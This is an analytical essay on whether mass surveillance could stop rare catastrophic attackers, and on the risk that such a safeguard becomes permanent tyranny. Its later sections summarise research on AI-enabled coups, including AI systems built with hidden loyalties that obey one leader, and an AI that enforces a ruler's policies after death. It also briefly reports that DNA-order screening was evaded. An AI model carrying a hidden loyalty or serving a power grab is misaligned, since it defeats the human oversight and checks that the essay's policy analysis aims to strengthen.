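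For slow organisations, researchers could compare how long it takes to install a fix with how long it takes attackers to exploit the flaw. They should publish figures for the slowest tenth of hospitals or water companies as well as the average, because attackers can choose the weakest. The number of successful attacks is harder to interpret, since it could rise just from attackers making more attempts. The average amount attackers spend per successful attack, including what they spend on failed attempts, would be a better measure of the balance between attack and defence. If that amount rises even as AI gets cheaper, defence is gaining.

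Armies can track the cost per interception in the same way, as long as they also measure it for large attacks. A system that stops nine out of ten drones in a small attack may stop a much smaller share when 500 arrive together.

In biology, health agencies could run exercises instead of waiting for real attacks to provide data. Participants would respond to an invented pathogen whose features they don't know in advance. The agencies would measure how many days it takes to detect the outbreak, how long it takes to supply enough masks, tests and vaccines to control it, and the cost per person. Repeating the exercise every year, and letting the attacking side use the latest technology, would show whether these delays were getting shorter or longer.

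## Can surveillance find a rare attacker?

Stopping attackers before they act matters more where defence cannot keep up with attack. Bostrom argues that if a technology let a few people devastate civilisation, states would need to be able to prevent such attacks with "extremely high reliability", even by people whom no punishment would deter. Whether surveillance could achieve this is a separate question from whether it would be desirable.

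Suppose software monitors 8 billion people, 8,000 of whom are planning mass murder. It flags 99 per cent of the plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 7,920 | 80 |
| Everyone else | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

The software is right about 99.9 per cent of people, yet only about one alarm in a thousand is real, because innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one. The general rule is:

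odds after an alarm = odds before it × (share of plotters flagged / share of innocent people flagged)

Here the alarm multiplies the odds by 99/0.1, or 990. That would be strong evidence against someone the police already suspected, but it raises the odds that a random member of the public is an attacker from one in a million to only about one in a thousand.

Arresting everyone the software flagged would jail about a thousand innocent people for every plotter and still leave 80 plotters free. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public would accept jailing about a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

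The result also depends on how often the software flags innocent people. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people each day, it raises 8 million false alarms daily. At ten minutes an alarm, about 167,000 officers could check them all, which a worldwide system could probably afford. But if each plotter sets off one alarm during the year, only about one alarm in 370,000 is real. An officer who checked 48 alarms a day would see a real plot about once in 33 years, and might well dismiss it.

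### Second checks and narrower searches

Investigators can check flagged people again. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 8,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters remain flagged, so almost half the remaining suspects are plotters. But the number of missed plotters rises from 80 to 159. If investigators instead pursued anyone flagged by either check, they would miss only about one plotter but have 16 million false alarms.

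Different surveillance programs' mistakes are usually related. If a chemistry teacher keeps solvents at home, any program that analyses footage of the shelves may flag the teacher as a threat. A different kind of evidence, such as a conversation with the teacher's employer, is more useful than another review of the footage.

Surveillance is also more likely to find a plot that takes longer to prepare. If a plot takes a year and a monthly check has an even chance of detecting it, the chance of missing it all twelve times is about one in 4,000. This assumes that the checks are independent, but a plotter who knows how to hide from the first may be able to hide from them all. And an attack that takes one afternoon to prepare may happen before there is a second check.

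The police could also search a smaller group. Suppose 100,000 people have the skills and equipment for an attack, and 80 of them are plotters. The original software would flag 79 plotters and about 100 innocent people. This is a great improvement only if the 7,920 plotters outside the group can't carry out the attack, since the police wouldn't be searching for them.

### When one success is too many

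Even a very reliable system can fail if enough people try. The table assumes 1,000 independent attempts.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

Several layers of protection can stop more attempts than any single layer. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attempts would together stop 99.9 per cent, but one well-informed attacker may know how to get past all three.

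### What bulk phone records achieved

The best-documented test of mass surveillance is a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected records of most Americans' phone calls. It stored who had called whom and when, but not what they said. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, intelligence agencies said that it or a separate foreign intelligence programme had helped in 54 counterterrorism cases.

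The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, examined the 12 cases that involved the phone records. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, who had sent money to al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before and might have found him anyway.

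Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by monitoring the email of a known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. On 6 and 7 September, somebody in the United States emailed the courier, urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, watched his home near Denver and followed him to New York. The police questioned an imam, who told Zazi they were interested in him, and Zazi abandoned the plot. The phone records supplied a new number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man.

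The records had some more modest uses. In five cases they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, which saved investigators from following false leads. Congress ended the government's bulk collection of the records in 2015.

The programme was only a partial test of the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes. Analysts started with a suspicious phone number and looked for its contacts, rather than searching the whole population for signs of an attack. The records also could not show what anyone was building at home. The PCLOB findings are strong evidence that collecting more data can add very little to ordinary investigation, but weaker evidence about cameras that watch everyone.

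### Reviews of foreign intelligence collection

A British review, *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016), was more favourable. Anderson's team assessed four powers to collect data in bulk, using about 60 case studies from the intelligence agencies and interviews with some 85 officials. They found a proven operational case for three: intercepting communications, acquiring records of communications and holding large sets of personal data. The case for the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk, was distinct but not yet proven. The team also found that other methods were often slower, more dangerous or less effective.

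The campaign group Liberty (2021) objected that the review had not tested whether the powers were necessary. Anderson did ask whether other methods could have produced the same results, but left Parliament to judge whether the powers were proportionate. The agencies supplied the case studies, which is a bigger limitation for the present question. Sixty successes show that bulk data can be useful, but not what share of plots it helps to stop.

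The other American programme in the list of 54, Section 702, collects the contents of messages from particular foreigners abroad. It had about 350,000 targets in 2025, or roughly one person in 24,000 worldwide. Analysts need a reason to choose each target, so a target is much more likely to be an attacker than the average person monitored by software that watches everybody.

PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes the programme as highly valuable and credits it with helping to prevent an attack inspired by Islamic State on a concert in Europe. In 2023 the FBI disrupted a possible attack on American infrastructure less than a month after it first identified the suspect and searched the Section 702 data for him.

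Staff wrote the 2026 report, and the board could not vote on it because only one member was serving. A quorum normally requires three, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The law behind the programme lapsed in June, but collection can continue until March 2027, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

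### Tips, suspicious purchases and missed warnings

Police learn of many plots from people who notice something and report it. Irving, writing for the research organisation RAND, describes a study of 640 plots between 1995 and 2020 to attack four or more people in a public place. The authorities or others stopped more than half before anyone was hurt, and two-thirds of those successes came from a public tip.

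An earlier study, the Institute for Homeland Security Solutions' *Building on Clues*, covers 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. Police or the public discovered more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots, while intelligence reporting supplied the first clue in 19 per cent, according to *The American Prospect*. The researchers relied on public sources and mostly domestic cases, so they may have undercounted the intelligence agencies' successes.

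Sellers can also spot possible attackers. In 2011 an American chemical supplier reported a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and the FBI found that he was trying to make a bomb. Such reports would have been less likely to expose Zazi, who was looking for an ingredient in home improvement stores.

None of these methods comes close to stopping 99.9 per cent of attempts. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 39 extremist or grievance-based attacks and 35 disrupted plots, so about 47 per cent of known attempts were disrupted. Nobody knows how many other plotters gave up. Some plots fail through the plotters' own mistakes, without police intervention, so START (2017), a terrorism research centre, separates them from "foiled" plots.

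Warning signs seem more useful in hindsight than they were before the attack. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) examines 171 American mass public shootings whose perpetrators had shown identifiable warning behaviour. These shootings averaged fewer than seven a year. If one American in 10,000 behaved similarly each year, about 34,000 people would do so, and only about one in 5,000 of them would attack.

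Collecting a warning is also easier than acting on it. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told American officials he was worried about his son's extremism. They added the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, to a database of about 550,000 names but did not stop him from flying. On Christmas Day he tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but his bomb malfunctioned.

### Would these methods catch someone planning far worse?

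Terrorism data may overstate how well tips would work against a lone attacker with a very destructive technology. CNA's *Domestic Terrorists' Contact with System Stakeholders Before Attacks* (2024) reports that people planning public violence often reveal their intentions, especially online or to people close to them. If everyone who knows about a plot has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it, a plot known to ten people has an 89 per cent chance of being reported, compared with 20 per cent for a plot known to only one person besides the attacker. A technology that lets one person do the work of ten therefore makes attacks easier to carry out and less likely to be reported.

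An attacker with a legitimate job as a scientist may also do nothing that looks unusual. The FBI later treated Bruce Ivins's late nights in the laboratory as evidence that he had prepared the 2001 anthrax letters, but many innocent scientists work late.

A very destructive attack may require months of work and unusual equipment, which would give investigators more chances to notice it. The police had many such chances with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Neighbours complained about fumes from its compound in 1994, and the police later found traces linked to sarin nearby. They planned a large raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult attacked the Tokyo underground two days earlier. Better surveillance might have supplied stronger evidence, but the police already had good reason to investigate and moved too slowly.

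### What AI changes

AI makes it much cheaper to examine the data that surveillance collects. A letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* warns that AI has made it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the American government to analyse people's data. A rough calculation supports this claim, though the letter gives no figures.

Bostrom assumes a budget of $140 per person a year for monitoring everyone, or about 2.4 cents per waking hour. Paying someone $10 an hour to watch one person would cost about $58,000 a year. At Google's 2025 list prices, one of its cheapest AI models could process an hour of low-resolution video with sound for roughly 6 cents. It would process only one frame a second, so it could miss quick or delicate movements. The same model could process transcripts of everything one person says in a year, at about 16,000 words a day, for less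 than a dollar.

Cost is therefore unlikely to remain the main obstacle, but accuracy may be. At a 2017 football final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts from a police face recognition system were wrong. Such systems have since improved greatly. In the year to September 2025, London's police scanned more than three million faces and reported ten false alerts.

Matching a face to a photograph on a list is much easier than recognising an attack in preparation. Developers can train face recognition software on millions of labelled pictures, but nobody has footage of people preparing to use a weapon that hasn't been invented. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems still struggled to count objects in an image and reason about physical space. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to tell a dangerous experiment from a harmless one that looks almost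 the same.

Even a familiar target can be hard to find when it is rare. In 2024 New York tested AI scanners in its subway to look for guns. In 2,749 scans, they produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. The false alarm rate was about 4 per cent, more than forty times the rate in the opening example.

Attackers also try to avoid detection, unlike most people in an ordinary accuracy test. If 5 per cent of plotters can reliably evade a system, it can catch at most 95 per cent of plotters. Cameras are also limited by where they are placed. Mother Jones puts the number of Flock cameras on American roads at 120,000, but a road camera cannot record what somebody is making in a basement.

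### Watching DNA orders instead of people

Some dangerous projects depend on a product that only a few companies sell. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is.

Suppose suppliers receive 10 million orders a year, ten of them malicious, and their screening has the same error rates as the software in the opening example. They would get about 10,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in a thousand would be real, which is no better than before because malicious orders are just as rare. But at two hours per case, about a dozen full-time specialists could investigate every alarm, while investigating 8 million people would take about 9,400 specialists. Investigators can also ask a customer's university what the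 DNA is for, and an innocent customer usually faces only a delay.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders has large gaps in practice. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, and the group has estimated that its members supply about 80 per cent of the market. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT used simple evasion methods to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that screening software often missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

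Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory:

- The United States announced in 2024 that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.
- Britain published screening guidance in 2024, but suppliers did not have to follow it.
- The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a law on biotechnology.

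A rule requiring all DNA suppliers to screen orders could matter more than better screening software. If 48 of 50 suppliers screen perfectly, an attacker who knows about the other two can still order from them. An attacker could also avoid the suppliers' screening by making DNA on a machine in their own laboratory, unless the machine screens each request. Screening also would not stop an attacker who steals a sample from a freezer.

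Despite these gaps, DNA screening currently looks like a better investment than watching everyone, because it examines far fewer events and intrudes much less on people. But screening works only if the attacker needs something that few companies supply, so it has no equivalent for Bostrom's imagined bomb made from glass and a battery.

### What would show that surveillance works?

Undercover tests are the most direct way to find out whether surveillance can catch a rare attacker. In 2015 American investigators smuggled fake weapons and explosives through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials could test a wider surveillance system by paying people to imitate the preparations for an attack with harmless materials. Its operators should not know when the tests will happen or what methods the testers will use.

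Proving that surveillance is highly reliable would take many tests. If a system catches every tester, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below about three divided by the number of tests. Showing that it stops at least 99.9 per cent of attempts would therefore take about 3,000 tests without a miss, and showing that it stops 99.999 per cent, the level needed for a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000 attempts, would take about 300,000. The result would apply only to attackers who behaved like the testers. A government could realistically show that surveillance reduces the number of attacks, but probably not that it is safe to rely on when a single successful attack could kill billions.

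The trial would also have to count false alarms among ordinary people for at least a year, including how many innocent people the police questioned, searched or arrested. A system that caught every tester by flagging a tenth of the population would be useless.

Intelligence agencies could learn more from past cases by giving independent reviewers a complete list of known plots, including those the agencies missed. Reviewers could record the first clue in each case and whether a targeted search would have found it. A better test would have two teams investigate the same old cases without knowing how they ended. One team would have bulk data, and the other would have only tips and targeted records. If the second team found the plotters as often and as quickly as the first, the bulk data would have added little.

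## Could a safeguard turn into permanent tyranny?

A surveillance system that misses a lone attacker may still work well against dissidents, who are more numerous and have to contact one another to organise. If a government built such a system to prevent a catastrophe and a tyrant later took control of it, the tyrant might be very hard to remove.

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. *Stable totalitarianism* would last for many centuries, or for ever. It is an extreme form of *lock-in*, in which a political order is so secure that later generations cannot change it. A permanent worldwide tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because it would destroy most of humanity's potential.

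### How tyrannies have ended

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of past regimes to war, internal resistance and failed succession. The example of freer countries has also played a part.

| What ended or softened the regime | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | Vietnam drove out Cambodia's Khmer Rouge after almost four years | A world government with no foreign enemies, or one state with far better weapons |
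| Revolt | Romanian soldiers joined the protests against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Surveillance that exposes organisers, and weapons that need no soldiers |
| Succession | Stalin's successors emptied most of his labour camps | Longer lives for rulers, or an AI system that continues their policies |
| Outside example | About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 | No freer country left to admire or flee to |

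The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the most important of these. He argued on Econlib (2005) that the future leaders of a totalitarian state with free neighbours have to learn about the outside world, or the country will fall dangerously behind its rivals, but what they learn may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma.

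Outside influence does not always weaken a regime. The political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with their government than those who could not, perhaps because the broadcasts entertained them. Being able to leave may matter more than access to foreign media. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* stresses that people could not escape a world government's policies by "voting with their feet".

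To last a thousand years, a tyranny would have to prevent nearly everything that could end it. Suppose a regime has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending through succession, 0.5 per cent through revolt and 0.5 per cent through defeat. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion. If it eliminates the risks of revolt and defeat, the chance is still only about one in 23,000. If it also cuts the yearly risk from succession to 0.05 per cent, the chance rises to about 61 per cent.

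AI might make that last step possible. A ruler could put an AI system in charge of the army and police, with orders to continue the same policies after the ruler's death. Copies and error-correcting software could keep its instructions from changing. But the ruler would first need an AI system that reliably did as intended for centuries, and developers cannot yet guarantee that even for much shorter periods.

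### Caplan's estimate and later ones

In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate changes greatly under different conditions, as 80,000 Hours also reports.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people remain free to make their own reproductive choices | 3% |
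| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Part of the 250-fold difference between the last two rows may come from tyranny causing unification, since a totalitarian state that conquered everyone else would also reduce the number of countries to one. Uniting the world peacefully would therefore not necessarily multiply the risk by 250, and the risk under a federation of democracies might be much lower than Caplan's 25 per cent.

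For the next century, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten centuries, would be about 0.5 per cent per century. The similarity is not strong confirmation, because both estimates are guesses and 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that controls only one large country.

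80,000 Hours has since become more concerned about the broader danger that AI could let a small group hold extreme power, whether or not a totalitarian state results. Its *Extreme power concentration* ranks this among the world's most pressing issues.

### AI-enabled coups

A coup normally needs many people's cooperation, and some of them may refuse or warn others. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

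- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army or government later adopts.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks.

A group could also gain power gradually, without a coup. Qureshi interviewed Hadshar in December 2025 about how this might happen. If AI did most of the work, for example, a government would depend less on its citizens as workers and taxpayers, and a strike would no longer put much pressure on it.

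These dangers exist whether or not anyone builds a worldwide safeguard. But a safeguard could make a coup easier by putting surveillance and automated force under one command. It could also make a coup harder if inspectors checked military AI for hidden loyalties and required it to refuse illegal orders.

### The stomp reflex

Cremer and Kemp use "stomp reflex" to mean governments' tendency to respond to a threat by extending their power. Governments often justify emergency powers by warning that the public will panic. According to Cremer and Kemp, disaster research shows that mass panic is a myth and that panic among elites is a real danger. They expect a threat of human extinction to produce especially extreme measures, because greater fear makes it easier to justify more power.

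They point to the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which expanded surveillance and detention. In an older example, a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic soon after Rafael Trujillo took power. He declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and ruled for three decades.

Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt to show that such powers can make a crisis worse. The study measured the emergency powers that constitutions make available, such as censoring the press or suspending rights, whether or not leaders used them. Cremer and Kemp, however, describe it as finding that more people die when leaders use more emergency provisions.

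Bjørnskov and Voigt found that natural disasters tended to kill more people in countries whose constitutions made more emergency powers available. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. They examined up to 1,511 country-years with a disaster, from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and controlled for the number of people affected, population, income, type of government, region and deaths in the previous year. They report the same finding in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (2024).

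They interpret this as cause and effect because governments do not choose when an earthquake happens. But governments and lawmakers do choose constitutions, and countries that let leaders suspend rights may also have worse building inspectors or more corrupt relief agencies. The regional controls would not remove such differences between neighbours. If using the powers was what killed people, the link should also have been clearer when a government had actually declared an emergency, but it was not.

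The study is therefore stronger evidence that broad powers fail to save lives than that they cause deaths. It is also weak evidence about how such powers would work against a deadly engineered virus, since limits on movement could do far more good in a pandemic than after an earthquake.

The evidence that governments break the rules in emergencies is firmer. Researchers who examined 853 declarations of emergency judged 115 (about 13%) unlawful, and autocracies broke the rules more often. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that this pattern reversed during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with a better rule of law and in countries whose constitutions gave governments more freedom in an emergency. This suggests that a government's good record in ordinary times doesn't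 guarantee that it will follow the law in an emergency.

### Thiel's warning and Palantir

Caplan warned in 2008 that people could use exaggerated fears of doomsday to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. Peter Thiel thinks this is the most likely way for a world state to arise, because a conqueror would meet resistance everywhere, while frightened people might willingly accept a ruler who promised peace and safety. Thiel, who is a Christian, identifies this ruler with the Antichrist. He points out that world government is the usual proposal for controlling nuclear weapons and AI, and says that controlling AI this way would require monitoring computers everywhere.

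So far, fear has strengthened national governments much more than global ones. The Baruch Plan failed within two years of Hiroshima, and during the Covid pandemic countries closed their borders and competed for vaccines. Public alarm about AI in 2026 has led to summits and lawsuits but no global authority. A worse catastrophe might change this, but the record gives more reason to fear powerful states than a world state.

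Thiel also co-founded and chairs Palantir, which sells software that combines and searches large data sets. Its customers include American intelligence and immigration agencies. When the columnist Ross Douthat suggested in a 2025 interview that an Antichrist might find such tools useful, Thiel replied that he didn't think he was helping to bring one about. Palantir says its customers control their own data and that its software can restrict and log access to it.

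An ordinary government can buy the tools of a surveillance state from private companies for routine purposes such as enforcing immigration law. The criticism points to this danger, which is missing from Thiel's argument. It does not refute the argument, since someone who sells surveillance software can still be right about world government.

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a company could refuse to let a government use its AI for certain purposes. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for illegal surveillance but insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. That could still include a great deal of surveillance, because American agencies can legally buy some kinds of personal data, such as location records, that they might otherwise need a warrant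 to obtain.

In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans after criticism. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

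Anthropic's refusal showed that a supplier can impose a limit and accept the consequences. But a determined government can get around such a limit by turning to another supplier, training its own model or downloading one. A law that binds every agency and supplier would be a stronger safeguard, provided the government obeyed it.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 2 to 7 per cent. The table adds the two risks, counting a catastrophe as one unit of harm and assuming that only one of the two can happen.

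| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if the outcomes are equally bad | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11 |
| Expected harm if tyranny is 1.5 times as bad | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.105 = 0.145 |

The safeguard is worth having in the first case but not in the second. It lowers the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by five, so it is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than 1.2 times as bad as the catastrophe.

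Whether permanent tyranny would be worse than the catastrophe a safeguard is meant to prevent depends on the catastrophe. Tyranny could be many times worse than a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, if the survivors rebuilt. Tyranny is harder to compare with extinction, but 80,000 Hours thinks it could be as bad or worse. A safeguard against civilisational devastation must therefore meet a stricter test than one against extinction.

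The result also depends on small differences between very uncertain numbers. If the chance of tyranny rose to 9 per cent instead of 7, the safeguard would fail even if the outcomes were equally bad. If better design held it to 4 per cent, the safeguard would pass unless tyranny was more than three times as bad. Improving the design may be more useful than refining the estimates.

Bostrom accepts that a captured world government might never allow the political experiments that could reveal a better system, but he still thinks some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. That is true when a safeguard passes the test above. He also argues that building a careful system early might prevent a hasty one, but this depends on how likely the hasty one is. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a frightening attack will lead to a hasty system, and a 15 per cent chance that such a system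 will become a permanent tyranny. The total risk is 6 per cent, so a careful system with a 5 per cent risk would be safer. If the chance of a hasty system is only 20 per cent, the risk of waiting falls to 3 per cent, and building early makes tyranny more likely.

### Do limits hold under pressure?

Dividing control among several bodies works best when they are independent of one another. If three bodies must approve each use of a system, and a tyrant has a separate 10 per cent chance of capturing each one, the chance of capturing all three is 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one political movement takes over all three at once, the total chance rises to about 5.1 per cent. The leaders of the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 at one point held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear attack.

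South Korea is a more encouraging case. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building. Some legislators climbed fences to get in, and all 190 legislators present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, but machines that obeyed only the president might have kept the legislators out.

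Hadshar's proposal to give several branches of government the best AI systems could help legislators and judges keep up with a president's staff. It would not help much if the president alone commanded the armed machines.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found signs that constitutions constrain even military governments in declaring emergencies. This does not show that rulers give up emergency powers once they have claimed them.

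Expiry dates can help because even a small yearly risk of abuse adds up over time. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended after two years, as planned. But after the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, extended it six times, and then wrote modified versions of several of its powers into ordinary law in 2017. The 1933 law that let Hitler legislate without parliament was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis controlled parliament, which renewed it.

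An expiry date is therefore most useful when the legislature is still independent and the fear has passed. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would make extensions harder, but would not stop a party that held nearly every seat. The system should also become unusable when its legal authority ends, unlike the Section 702 programme, which can keep collecting messages after its law lapses.

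Courts have a mixed record in emergencies. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast as a wartime threat. Judges have been bolder once the fear has passed, if they know what the government is doing. A secret court approved the bulk collection of American phone records in 2006, and a federal appeals court ruled it unlawful in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden had revealed it. A court that oversees surveillance would need its own technical staff, complete records and an advocate who argues against the government.

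Technical limits can work without anyone's goodwill, but only while the technology stays in place. For example, a system of structured transparency could require several keys to unlock a recording, but a government that controlled the cameras could replace the software. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the FBI paid someone else to unlock it.

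It is safer not to collect or keep the most dangerous data. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept a thorough population register that recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's Jews were killed, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, but the register made the killers' work easier. The officials who built it had not intended this, and the Dutch courts and parliament could not prevent its misuse once another government took over.
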